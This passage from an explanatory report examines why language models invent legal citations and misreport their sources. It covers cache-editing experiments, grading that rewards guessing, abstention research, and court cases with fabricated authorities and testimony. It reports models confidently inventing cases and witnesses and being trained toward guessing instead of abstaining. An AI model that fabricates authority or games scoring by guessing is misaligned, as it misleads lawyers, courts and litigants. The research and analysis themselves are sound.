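|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

The researchers considered three explanations for these reports. The model might reread the document when asked about the source, judge whether the answer agrees with what it learned in training, or read a trace left in its internal state when it answered.

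To test these explanations, they edited the model's key-value cache. For each token it reads or writes, a model stores two sets of numbers at every layer, called keys and values. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the same question produces different keys and values after a document about Paris than after one about snow. The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

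After a model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", the researchers first deleted the document's part of the cache, or replaced it with the part for the sentence about Ottawa. They left the question and answer alone. If the model reread the document to report where its answer came from, its report should have changed. The report didn't change in any run on any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document when asked, which showed that the edit had worked. The report also stayed the same when a model had answered from its own knowledge and the researchers then gave it a document that supported its answer.

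They then paired runs that had both answered "Paris", one after reading the sentence about Paris and the other after reading the sentence about snow. They copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run into the other. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, and the receiving run kept its own document. In every pair, the receiving run's report now matched the run that supplied the state. Copying the state from a run of the same kind changed nothing.

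This result counts against the second explanation as well as the first. If the model had judged "Paris" against its own knowledge, identical answers should have led to identical reports. The third explanation fits both results. When Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the single sentences, 97 to 100 per cent of reports followed the transplanted state.

In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also narrowed down which part of the state affected the reports. They compared runs with supporting and irrelevant documents and found the average direction in which the cached numbers differed at each layer. Copying only the components along these directions changed 98 per cent of reports in one model and all of them in the other. When they transplanted the full state but kept the original values along these directions, almost no reports changed. Applying the directions while the model was answering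 could also change which source supplied the answer.

These results do not show that source reports are reliable. The 100 per cent figure measures how often reports followed the edit, not how often they were correct. The researchers had also kept only runs in which both the answer and the original report were as expected. This made sense for testing what causes a report, but it removed most of the cases that would show how often reports are wrong.

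The report that the researchers expected could itself be wrong. They had checked beforehand that every model could already identify Paris as the capital of France. When the document also said so, they expected the model to name the document as its source, but it could have answered from its weights. The invented memo's sentence about caps between businesses has the same problem, because a model that behaved like these four would name Case A whether or not it had used the case.

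The trace may record that the document offered a suitable answer, not that the model used it. Transplanting the state of the question alone changed at least 75 per cent of reports in three of the four models, while transplanting that of the answer alone changed at most 3 per cent. The question's state was complete before the model wrote the first word of its answer, so it can't record how the model wrote the answer, although it might contain an early choice of source.

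Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate having a document available from using it. They kept a false document fixed and changed only the instructions, so that the model followed the document in one run and its own knowledge in the other. Directions derived from this comparison also changed many reports. But the two runs gave different answers, so the directions could reflect the answer's content as well as its source, a question they leave open.

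The test also offers only two replies, "document" and "own knowledge". Neither describes an inference well, such as the memo's sentence about late delivery, which follows from clause 12.2 and Case A together. The experiments used only one wording of the source question, and conversations in the main test were a few hundred tokens at most, far shorter than a typical contract.

### Comparing internal states with and without the document

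Another approach doesn't ask the model for a report at all. Yu and colleagues call their comparison of internal states with and without a passage Computational Reality Monitoring, after the human ability. At each chosen layer, they reduce the difference to one number:

shift = (state with passage − state without passage) · v

Each state is a list of thousands of numbers, taken at the last token of the input. The direction v is the one along which these differences vary most across 100 passages. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products, which gives the size of the shift along v. A simple statistical classifier uses the shifts from roughly ten to twenty layers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

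The scores of 0.71 to 0.95 for the nine models are AUCs, or areas under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. An AUC of 0.95 means that, given a random passage from each group, the classifier ranks the presumed training passage higher 95 per cent of the time. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

Even with a high AUC, the source of any single answer remains uncertain, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The model may read and use a passage that was in its training data, or answer from its weights when the passage is new because it has learned something similar elsewhere.

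The classifier may also be detecting something other than training. On MIMIR, another set of passages, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues attribute these low scores to the two groups of passages coming from different kinds of source. But they also describe their book test as a split by domain, and the classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on that test, so their explanation seems incomplete.

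The classifier could also have learned some difference between older and newer Wikipedia articles, because the presumed training passages in the main test are all older than the others. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores by less than 0.06 in three models, which makes topic an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out age.

Contracts would also be difficult for the method because it depends on a clear division between seen and unseen text. A private agreement is new to the model as a document, but its cap on liability may repeat wording from thousands of public contracts, so there is no simple answer to whether the model has seen the clause before.

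### How well does the comparison with people hold?

A model that can reread its context may not do so when someone asks about a source. Most of the models Ranjan and colleagues tested did badly although the conversation was still part of their input. The models Afendulev and colleagues tested could quote the replacement document, but it had no effect on their source reports. These results partly answer the objection that a model, unlike a person, can go back over a conversation, so giving the wrong source is a failure to search rather than to remember.

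The objection is stronger as practical advice, because software can compare a supposed quotation with the contract word for word, which no psychologist can do with a memory. But a generated completion has no original to compare it with.

The effect of related words also seems to count against the analogy. In people, related words encourage false memories, such as remembering "sleep", because they come to mind easily. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiments, models made slightly fewer copying errors when the two words were more closely related. The researchers suggest that a related word is easier to copy because the model was already likely to produce it.

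This is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears. The experiment with people measured memories of words they had never heard, while the result for models concerns copying a word already in their context. Relatedness had almost no effect on whether the models identified the source correctly. All the pairs also came from lists of related words, so the experiment never compared related pairs with unrelated ones. A closer test would check whether models more often credit the user with a word they generated themselves when that word was easy to produce.

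The best evidence for the analogy between models and people is the cues that models use. Wang and colleagues' models relied on style, formatting and success, much as people may attribute a statement to a newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. These cues fail when a text's style doesn't match its source. Models are also strongly biased towards one answer, so measures such as d' are useful even if models and people work differently.

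The underlying processes also seem to differ. In the fame experiment, the ease of reading a name influenced people's judgement. G. and Lindsey's model read its own text with greater certainty, which might have served as a similar cue, but its report about authorship did not seem to depend on it. Li and colleagues' models relied on a label that software had attached to the message, whereas human memories have no such label in Johnson and Raye's theory.

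The trace that Afendulev and colleagues found could be a label of this kind. A small part of the cached state determines nearly every report, and later changes to the document do not affect it. But if the trace records only that the document contained a suitable answer, the model is still inferring the source from a cue. That cue would usually be right, but it would be uninformative when the document and the weights supply the same answer.

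An experiment could distinguish a true record of the source from a cue based on what was available by using runs in which the document contained the answer but the model demonstrably didn't use it. The model would report "own knowledge" if it relied on a true record, and "document" if it relied on the cue. It is hard to prove that the model didn't use the document, because getting the same answer without it is not enough.

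## Why does a model make fluent legal claims that nothing supports?

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards the model for giving high probabilities to the text in a very large collection. It doesn't require the model to have a source for what it writes. The trained model then favours plausible continuations. Lawyers write many sentences like "Under Case B, the cap applies even if the breach was deliberate", so this one is equally plausible in a legal memo whether or not Case B exists.

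### Facts that appear only once

False statements in the training text cause some of a model's errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would make others even if every training document were true. They compare writing with a simpler task, in which a classifier labels finished statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from true text and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier, if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. They prove that:

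error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is small when the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to produce this match. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a person's birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

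A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed from the number of items that appear in it only once. When many items appear only once, many others are probably missing.

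The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because it covers only calibrated models. A model that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, also rejects the claim of inevitability in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) no longer sets a minimum rate of hallucination once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of possible statements it leaves out. This limit probably matters little in law, because the number of possible false statements about cases is enormous.

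The theorem helps explain why a model lacks the details of an obscure case, but not why it supplies a case anyway when it could write that it has no authority for the point.

### Grading that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. They also compare versions of it on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

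Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 legal questions with certainty and have a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model guesses on those 40 and the other abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score for accuracy | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

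The guessing model wins on accuracy although nearly a third of its answers are false. If each error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right has this expected score:

p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is higher than that of abstaining only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75 per cent. An answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, while one with a 90 per cent chance has 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

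*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. In another test, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

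Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75 per cent, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75 and 90 per cent each would have scored better by never answering.

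A small change to the prompt could also stop a model from abstaining. Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 75 per cent it answered only 1 per cent of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered to at least 93 per cent. If legal agents behave similarly, a lawyer who asks for a short answer could unintentionally make the agent answer questions it would otherwise decline.

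Moon's main results are about how models respond to a rule in the prompt, so they don't show whether models learned to guess because of how they were graded during development. A direct test would train otherwise identical models under the two scoring schemes and compare how often they invent answers.

### Recognising a name

Anthropic's 2025 research on circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal components affect one another, found a more specific cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some components, active by default, favoured declining to answer. When the model recognised a well-known name, other components suppressed them and the model answered. This can produce a false answer when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper written by other people. People in the fame experiment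 similarly mistook the familiarity of "Sebastian Weisdorf" for fame. A well-known judge's name might likewise lead a legal agent to supply a decision that the judge never wrote.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models just before the first word of a reply. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering:

margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention

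The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. But the margin still favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The researchers traced the decision to about 5 per cent of the components in a typical model. Components that favoured answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

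In Anthropic's account, the model declines by default, whereas in Nguyen and colleagues' account, a tendency to answer builds up first. Both may be right, because the two teams studied different models and different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues' division of the components is also not clear-cut, since removing those that favoured answering switched far more decisions from abstaining to answering than from answering to abstaining.

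The paper's strongest evidence that models fail to use useful information is that a small classifier given these components was right about whether to answer in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the models' own margin. The experiment covers only questions that have no answer, or none in the text provided. A request for a case supporting a point that no court has decided is such a question, but a request for the holding of a real case is not.

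### Choosing between a document and training

Sometimes the document in the context window contains the answer and the model still writes something else. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) examines how the authority with which a document presents a claim affects whether the model follows it. The prompts made a false claim about a familiar fact and varied only how they presented it. One version stated, "The grass is definitely purple." Another called the same claim an unverified rumour. The model then had to complete "The grass is" with one of twelve colours. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the document's answer 90 per cent of the time after the firm wording and 14 per cent after the rumour.

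To see what carried this effect, the researchers first used prompts in which the document and the model's parametric knowledge agreed. At each layer, they took the average difference between the internal states after firm and doubtful wording, which gave them a direction for authority. They then went back to the false claims and exchanged the values along this direction between matching firm and doubtful prompts, at eight layers:

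new state = old state + (value from the other prompt − own value) × direction

The paper reports that the exchange reproduced 68 per cent of the shift between firm and doubtful wording in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo, while random directions reproduced almost none. These percentages sum the effects of exchanging values both ways, so a complete swap of behaviour would score 200 per cent. On average, a single exchange closed 15 to 34 per cent of the gap. The direction therefore affects the choice but leaves most of the influence of authority unexplained.

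The direction learned from colours also transferred poorly to other questions. When the task was to name the material an object is made of, it closed only 9 per cent of the gap, compared with 57 per cent for a direction learned from materials. However, values taken from the colour prompts closed 68 per cent of the gap when the researchers inserted them along the materials direction. The models may represent authority in both tasks, but along different directions.

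The direction distinguished firm from doubtful wording almost perfectly when transferred between questions about states and questions about countries, but changing it at any one layer barely affected the answers. A developer could therefore accurately detect how authoritative a document seems to a model and still be unable to make the model follow it.

These percentages come from small models choosing a single word, so they are weak evidence about contract review. The effect of wording still calls for care, because contracts rarely include a statement that they are authoritative. A model might be more likely to replace a clause with the usual rule from its training if the document is marked "unconfirmed draft". More forceful language from the user may not help, since changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" affected Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point.

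### What makes law prone to this?

An American case citation gives the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, and usually the court and year. A model can learn this form from a vast number of examples. But the numbers are nearly arbitrary, so a model can produce a perfectly formed citation without having learned the facts that belong in it.

Most decisions are rarely discussed after the court issues them, while a few famous ones appear constantly. Courts also describe tests, burdens and remedies in much the same words from one case to the next, so a sentence about one holding often reads just as naturally with another case's name.

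In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence of where models go wrong. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, without retrieval, on fourteen tasks, from naming the court that heard a case to stating its central holding. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the United States federal courts. On questions with an answer on record, the error rate ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still informative.

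Errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, where cases begin. This is partly because of the test design. When the task was to name the court, the citation in the question identified the Supreme Court but left 13 possible courts of appeals or 94 possible district courts. The pattern reversed in one task, where GPT-4 had to supply citations after seeing some examples. It got 69 per cent wrong for the Supreme Court and 27 per cent wrong for the district courts, possibly because Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors.

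Differences between Supreme Court cases are better evidence. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's decisions by how central they are in the network of citations between cases. Errors were less common for more central decisions, and in three of the models they fell sharply among the top tenth. This fits the argument about rare facts, although the researchers did not measure how often each case appeared in the training data. The models also attributed far too many opinions to certain justices. Llama 2, for example, favoured Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century judge.

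The models often accepted false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked them about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled cases it has never overruled. Three models accepted the premise between 52 and 99 per cent of the time. Llama 2 did so only 2 per cent of the time, but it often rejected the question by wrongly stating that a real case or judge did not exist.

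The models' confidence did not give users much warning of errors either. Dahl and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. All four models, including GPT-3.5, were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did.

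Newer models have learned more case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave ten of them a citation and five possible holdings with no other context. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, picked the right holding 74 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Choosing from a list is easier than stating a holding unaided, so this result isn't directly comparable with Dahl and colleagues' results. Even so, research that Demir cites found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

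### When the right authority is missing

Most tests of legal knowledge include the right answer among the options, but a lawyer's search may turn up nothing that supports the point. Demir's main experiment tests what models do when no option is right, using the 5,314 test passages in CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, with the court's description of the holding blanked out, and the model chooses from five holdings. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 passages by replacing the true holding with a similar one from a different case.

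Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those passages. Demir also tested four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and they picked a wrong holding in 30 to 61 per cent. In one passage, about a remedy that a court had declined to create, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

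Demir reports missed abstentions and needless ones separately, so d' and c can be calculated. In the table below, a hit means choosing "none" when the right holding was missing, and a false alarm means choosing "none" when the right holding was there.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19% | 3% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
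| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 2% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 70% | 26% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Jev picked the fewest wrong holdings because it abstained far more readily than GPT-4o-mini, including on a quarter of the passages where the right holding was available. It was only slightly better than GPT-4o-mini at detecting that the right holding was missing. Gemini was much better at distinguishing passages where the right holding was available from those where it was missing.

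All six generative models had a positive c, meaning that they were biased against abstaining, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. But all four decision models had the same bias, though Jev's was very slight, and some bias was reasonable because the right holding was present in 69 per cent of passages. The bias alone is therefore not enough to show that grading caused it.

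In a pilot with 1,000 passages, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the right legal holding for each passage and state its confidence. When the right holding was not among the options, the model still picked one 60 per cent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91 per cent. Treating answers below 90 per cent confidence as abstentions removed many of the errors, so the stated confidence was somewhat informative. A user would need passages with known answers to choose that threshold.

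Comparing two models was more useful. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a cheap decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. This reduced wrong holdings from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of all passages, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong citation is sufficiently worse than an unnecessary lookup, and Demir knows of no study that measures this.

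Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and the generative ones used little or no reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. But the test made abstaining unusually easy by listing "none" as an option. An agent drafting a memo isn't given that option, and Moon's results suggest that naming it makes a large difference. The agent can also invent a case, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

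### Is there a source judgement to fail?

One objection to calling any of this failed source monitoring is that a model may not monitor sources at all. It may write the sentences about Case A and Case B without judging the source of either. Rare facts and rewards for guessing could alone explain the invented case.

Moon's results partly support this objection. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply and the threshold was 75 per cent, the models gave few answers, but 84 per cent of those were right. When they had to answer every question, they were right only 35 to 61 per cent of the time. The models could evidently tell some good answers from bad ones, but mostly did not act on this until the prompt offered abstention.

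Nguyen and colleagues found internal signals, present before a model writes anything, that affect whether it answers. This counts against the strongest form of the objection. But detecting whether a question has an answer is different from identifying the answer's source. A model's internal signals might correctly indicate that it can state the deadline in Rule 4 without indicating whether the deadline came from the rule's text or from training.

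The trace underlying models' reports about their sources is closer to a source judgement, and editing it during an answer could change whether the answer came from the document or the model's weights. This shows that the trace can influence which source the model uses, but not that the model checks where a claim came from before presenting it as authority.

An experiment could settle whether a model uses a source judgement during ordinary drafting, when nobody asks about sources. Researchers would compare true sentences based on a clause in the context window with equally confident true sentences based only on training, with a contract of similar length in the window both times. If an internal signal separated the two groups, researchers could edit that signal while the model was writing. If the model responded by adding a warning, running a search or dropping a citation, it would be using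 a source judgement, and that judgement could fail. If the edit changed only the model's later answers about its sources, the objection would hold for drafting, and a lawyer could expect no warning about Case B unless someone asked for one.

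## How do invented citations arise, and how common are they now?

Case B in the invented memo has only a name. Invented cases in real court documents usually have a full citation, parts of which are often genuine.

### The parts of a false citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) illustrates the American citation format with a real example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit issued this decision in 1993, and it begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series (F.2d). A reporter is a series of law reports. Page 767 is the pinpoint, the specific page being cited, and lawyers often add a quotation from the decision. The citation is correct only if all these parts belong together.

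In one of the false citations that Liu and colleagues describe, most of the parts do belong together:

| Part | In the false citation | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* | A title that many real decisions share, but not the decision at this reference |
| Volume, reporter and page | 995 F.2d 348 | A real page, in *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| Court and year | 2d Cir. 1993 | Correct for *Malcolm* |

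It makes little sense to ask which part of the citation is wrong. The model may have attached the wrong numbers to a grand jury case or the wrong name to a page of *Malcolm*, or there may have been no particular case behind the citation. The invented housing decision *El Gendi* also paired a case name with the reference number of a different, real case.

A false citation can also combine real and invented parts. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, supposedly a state court decision of 27 March 2019. Its number in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, belongs to a federal decision from New York dated one day later. Another filing cited a real case, the 1991 Supreme Court decision *Chambers v. NASCO*, but quoted words that do not appear in it. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a $21 million dispute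 between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on an AI-invented ruling attributed to a real senior judge.

Such mixtures are what we should expect from a model that writes a citation from left to right, fitting each part to the ones before it. Suppose a model has just named a real but little-known case. It has a 90 per cent chance of giving the right reporter. If it does, it has a 60 per cent chance of the right volume, then a 50 per cent chance of the right page, and then a 90 per cent chance of the right court and year. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the one a language model's probabilities obey:

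0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24

The model has at least an even chance of getting each part of a citation right, but about three citations in four have at least one part wrong. If the case name is invented, no numbers can be right, but the model will probably supply some anyway because it has learned the usual form of a citation.

### Do people make the same mistake?

People also combine parts of separate memories. Someone who has studied the words "blackmail" and "jailbird" may later claim to have seen "blackbird". Psychologists call this a conjunction error. Both halves are familiar, but the person has lost track of which halves belonged together. The source monitoring framework can explain this, because a person has to link an item to the right features of the occasion to know where it came from.

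*Graham v. Nyquist (1974)*, which a litigant without a lawyer cited in a federal court in Nevada, looks like an error of this kind. The case doesn't exist, but the Supreme Court decided *Graham v. Richardson* in 1971 and *Nyquist v. Mauclet* in 1977, both about noncitizens' access to public benefits. A model could have joined the two names because they appear in similar legal discussions, or it could have paired two surnames that are fairly common in American case law. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

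Real volume and page numbers are even weaker evidence that a model has recombined real cases. Nearly every page of a bound volume of decisions belongs to some case, so a model that picked numbers at random would often hit a real one. For this reason, when Liu and colleagues made false citations to test citation-checking software, they invented the reporter's name as well as the numbers to be sure that the citations led nowhere. A model could also give the correct year in the grand jury example without remembering *Malcolm*, because the volumes appear in date order and a model can learn which years go with which volumes. To show that models recombine real cases, researchers would have to find that the parts come from related cases more often than chance predicts.

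The comparison with people is also loose because a person who makes a conjunction error has seen both items and misjudges a memory. A model's weights hold no separate records of cases to combine wrongly, and the model may generate a citation without any process that judges its source.

Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten citation errors in briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers are unlikely to have used language models. These were copying errors, such as volume 624 for 642 or "Plyer" for "Plyler", and a reader can usually work out which case the lawyer meant. An invented citation, by contrast, may be impossible to correct because it has no original. Invented citations also appeared in court before language models, but rarely, according to Liu and colleagues.

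### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues also measured how often models fabricate citations when drafting legal documents. They collected court filings that contained AI-generated errors and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees. It includes her reasons, such as having no income of her own, and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

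The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so people without lawyers probably used them. The researchers checked all of the more than 8,000 case citations in the drafts in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. They counted a citation as fabricated if it matched no real case or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

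The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25 per cent of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23 per cent. The rate then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. A difference this large between that version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001).

The newer models also cited more cases in each document. If fabrications occurred independently, the probability of at least one in a document with n citations would be:

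1 − (1 − fabrication rate)ⁿ

| Citations in the document | GPT-3.5 (25%) | Best GPT-4o (1.23%) | GPT-5.1 (6.57%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 76% | 6% | 29% |
| 10 | 94% | 12% | 49% |
| 20 | over 99% | 22% | 74% |

At GPT-5.1's rate, a draft with 20 citations would probably contain at least one fabrication, even though more than 93 per cent of the model's citations are real. Fabrications may well cluster in certain documents, such as those on obscure points of law. Fewer documents would then be affected, but each affected document would contain more fabrications. Either way, a lawyer has to check every citation, and checking twice as many takes about twice as long.

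Each check also became harder. The typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. A lawyer may recognise a famous decision but has to look up an obscure one, which may not be in a free database such as CourtListener. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Failing to find a case there is therefore weak evidence that a model invented it. Commercial databases cover more, but a single search can cost up to $100. In Canada, where the free database CanLII holds nearly all recent judgments, one tribunal described the same check as "a simple search".

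Obscurity can't be the main reason fabrication rates differ between models, even though the argument about rare facts predicts more errors with obscure cases. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, and one of them had the lowest fabrication rate.

The rates are a lower bound on the citation errors in these drafts because they leave out wrong page references, altered quotations and real cases cited for propositions they do not support. The researchers based their prompts on filings that already contained errors, which may concern points on which models are unusually likely to invent authority. A random sample of lawyers' requests might therefore give lower rates. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is fairer because both received the same prompts.

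The experiment compares models, not drafting with and without search, so it gives no estimate of how much search would help. Search should in principle help a great deal, because a model that has opened a decision can copy the citation from it. Demir cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. That figure includes real cases that the tools described wrongly, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.1's 6.57 per cent. Both sets of results predate the models of late 2026.

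Even when a tool can search, users may not know whether it has done so. Lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. According to Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. The lawyer mistook generated completions for retrieved authority, which is an error about sources regardless of what happened inside the model.

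### From *Mata v. Avianca* to invented witnesses

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, made the problem famous. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Shin (2023) reported in *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court* that one of the lawyers had thought ChatGPT was "a super search engine".

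When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated these too, and they contained more false citations. Charlotin's online database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the judge found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after they were questioned. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the ruling's central point, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

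The copies were worthless as a check because they came from the same source as the citations. Lawyers still make similar mistakes. In June 2026, Masnick reported that lawyers for an American campaign group were caught citing fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

A month before *Mata*, an appeal court in Western Australia rejected authorities that did not exist, although it could only suspect that AI had produced them.

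In 2026, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, also cited an invented case to the High Court. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* article reporting that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A search page can show a generated completion beside links to real documents, and a reader may easily mistake it for one of the results.

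*ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) describes a brief filed in New Mexico that contained testimony nobody had given. The lawyer, Stephen Aarons, was representing Oscar Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for killing the mother of his children. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".

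Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists the errors the court identified. The brief included four witnesses who did not exist, two of them described as police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people, including a claim that the defendant had threatened one of them, and misrepresented two real decisions. In September 2026, the court held the lawyer, Aarons, in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred the matter to the disciplinary board. Aarons told Reuters that it was an honest mistake. The appeal was still pending, and a public defender was now handling it.

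The lawyers in *Mata* asked for cases without supplying any, so the model had only its training to draw on. Aarons supplied a record of the trial, but the model still generated testimony that was not in it. The equivalent error in a contract review would be generating a clause that the contract doesn't contain.

The cause is uncertain. The model may have been given more material than it could read in full, or it may have filled out the account with witnesses typical of murder trials. The transcript could also have contained wrong names, but that would hardly explain whole passages of false testimony.

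### What the number of cases can show

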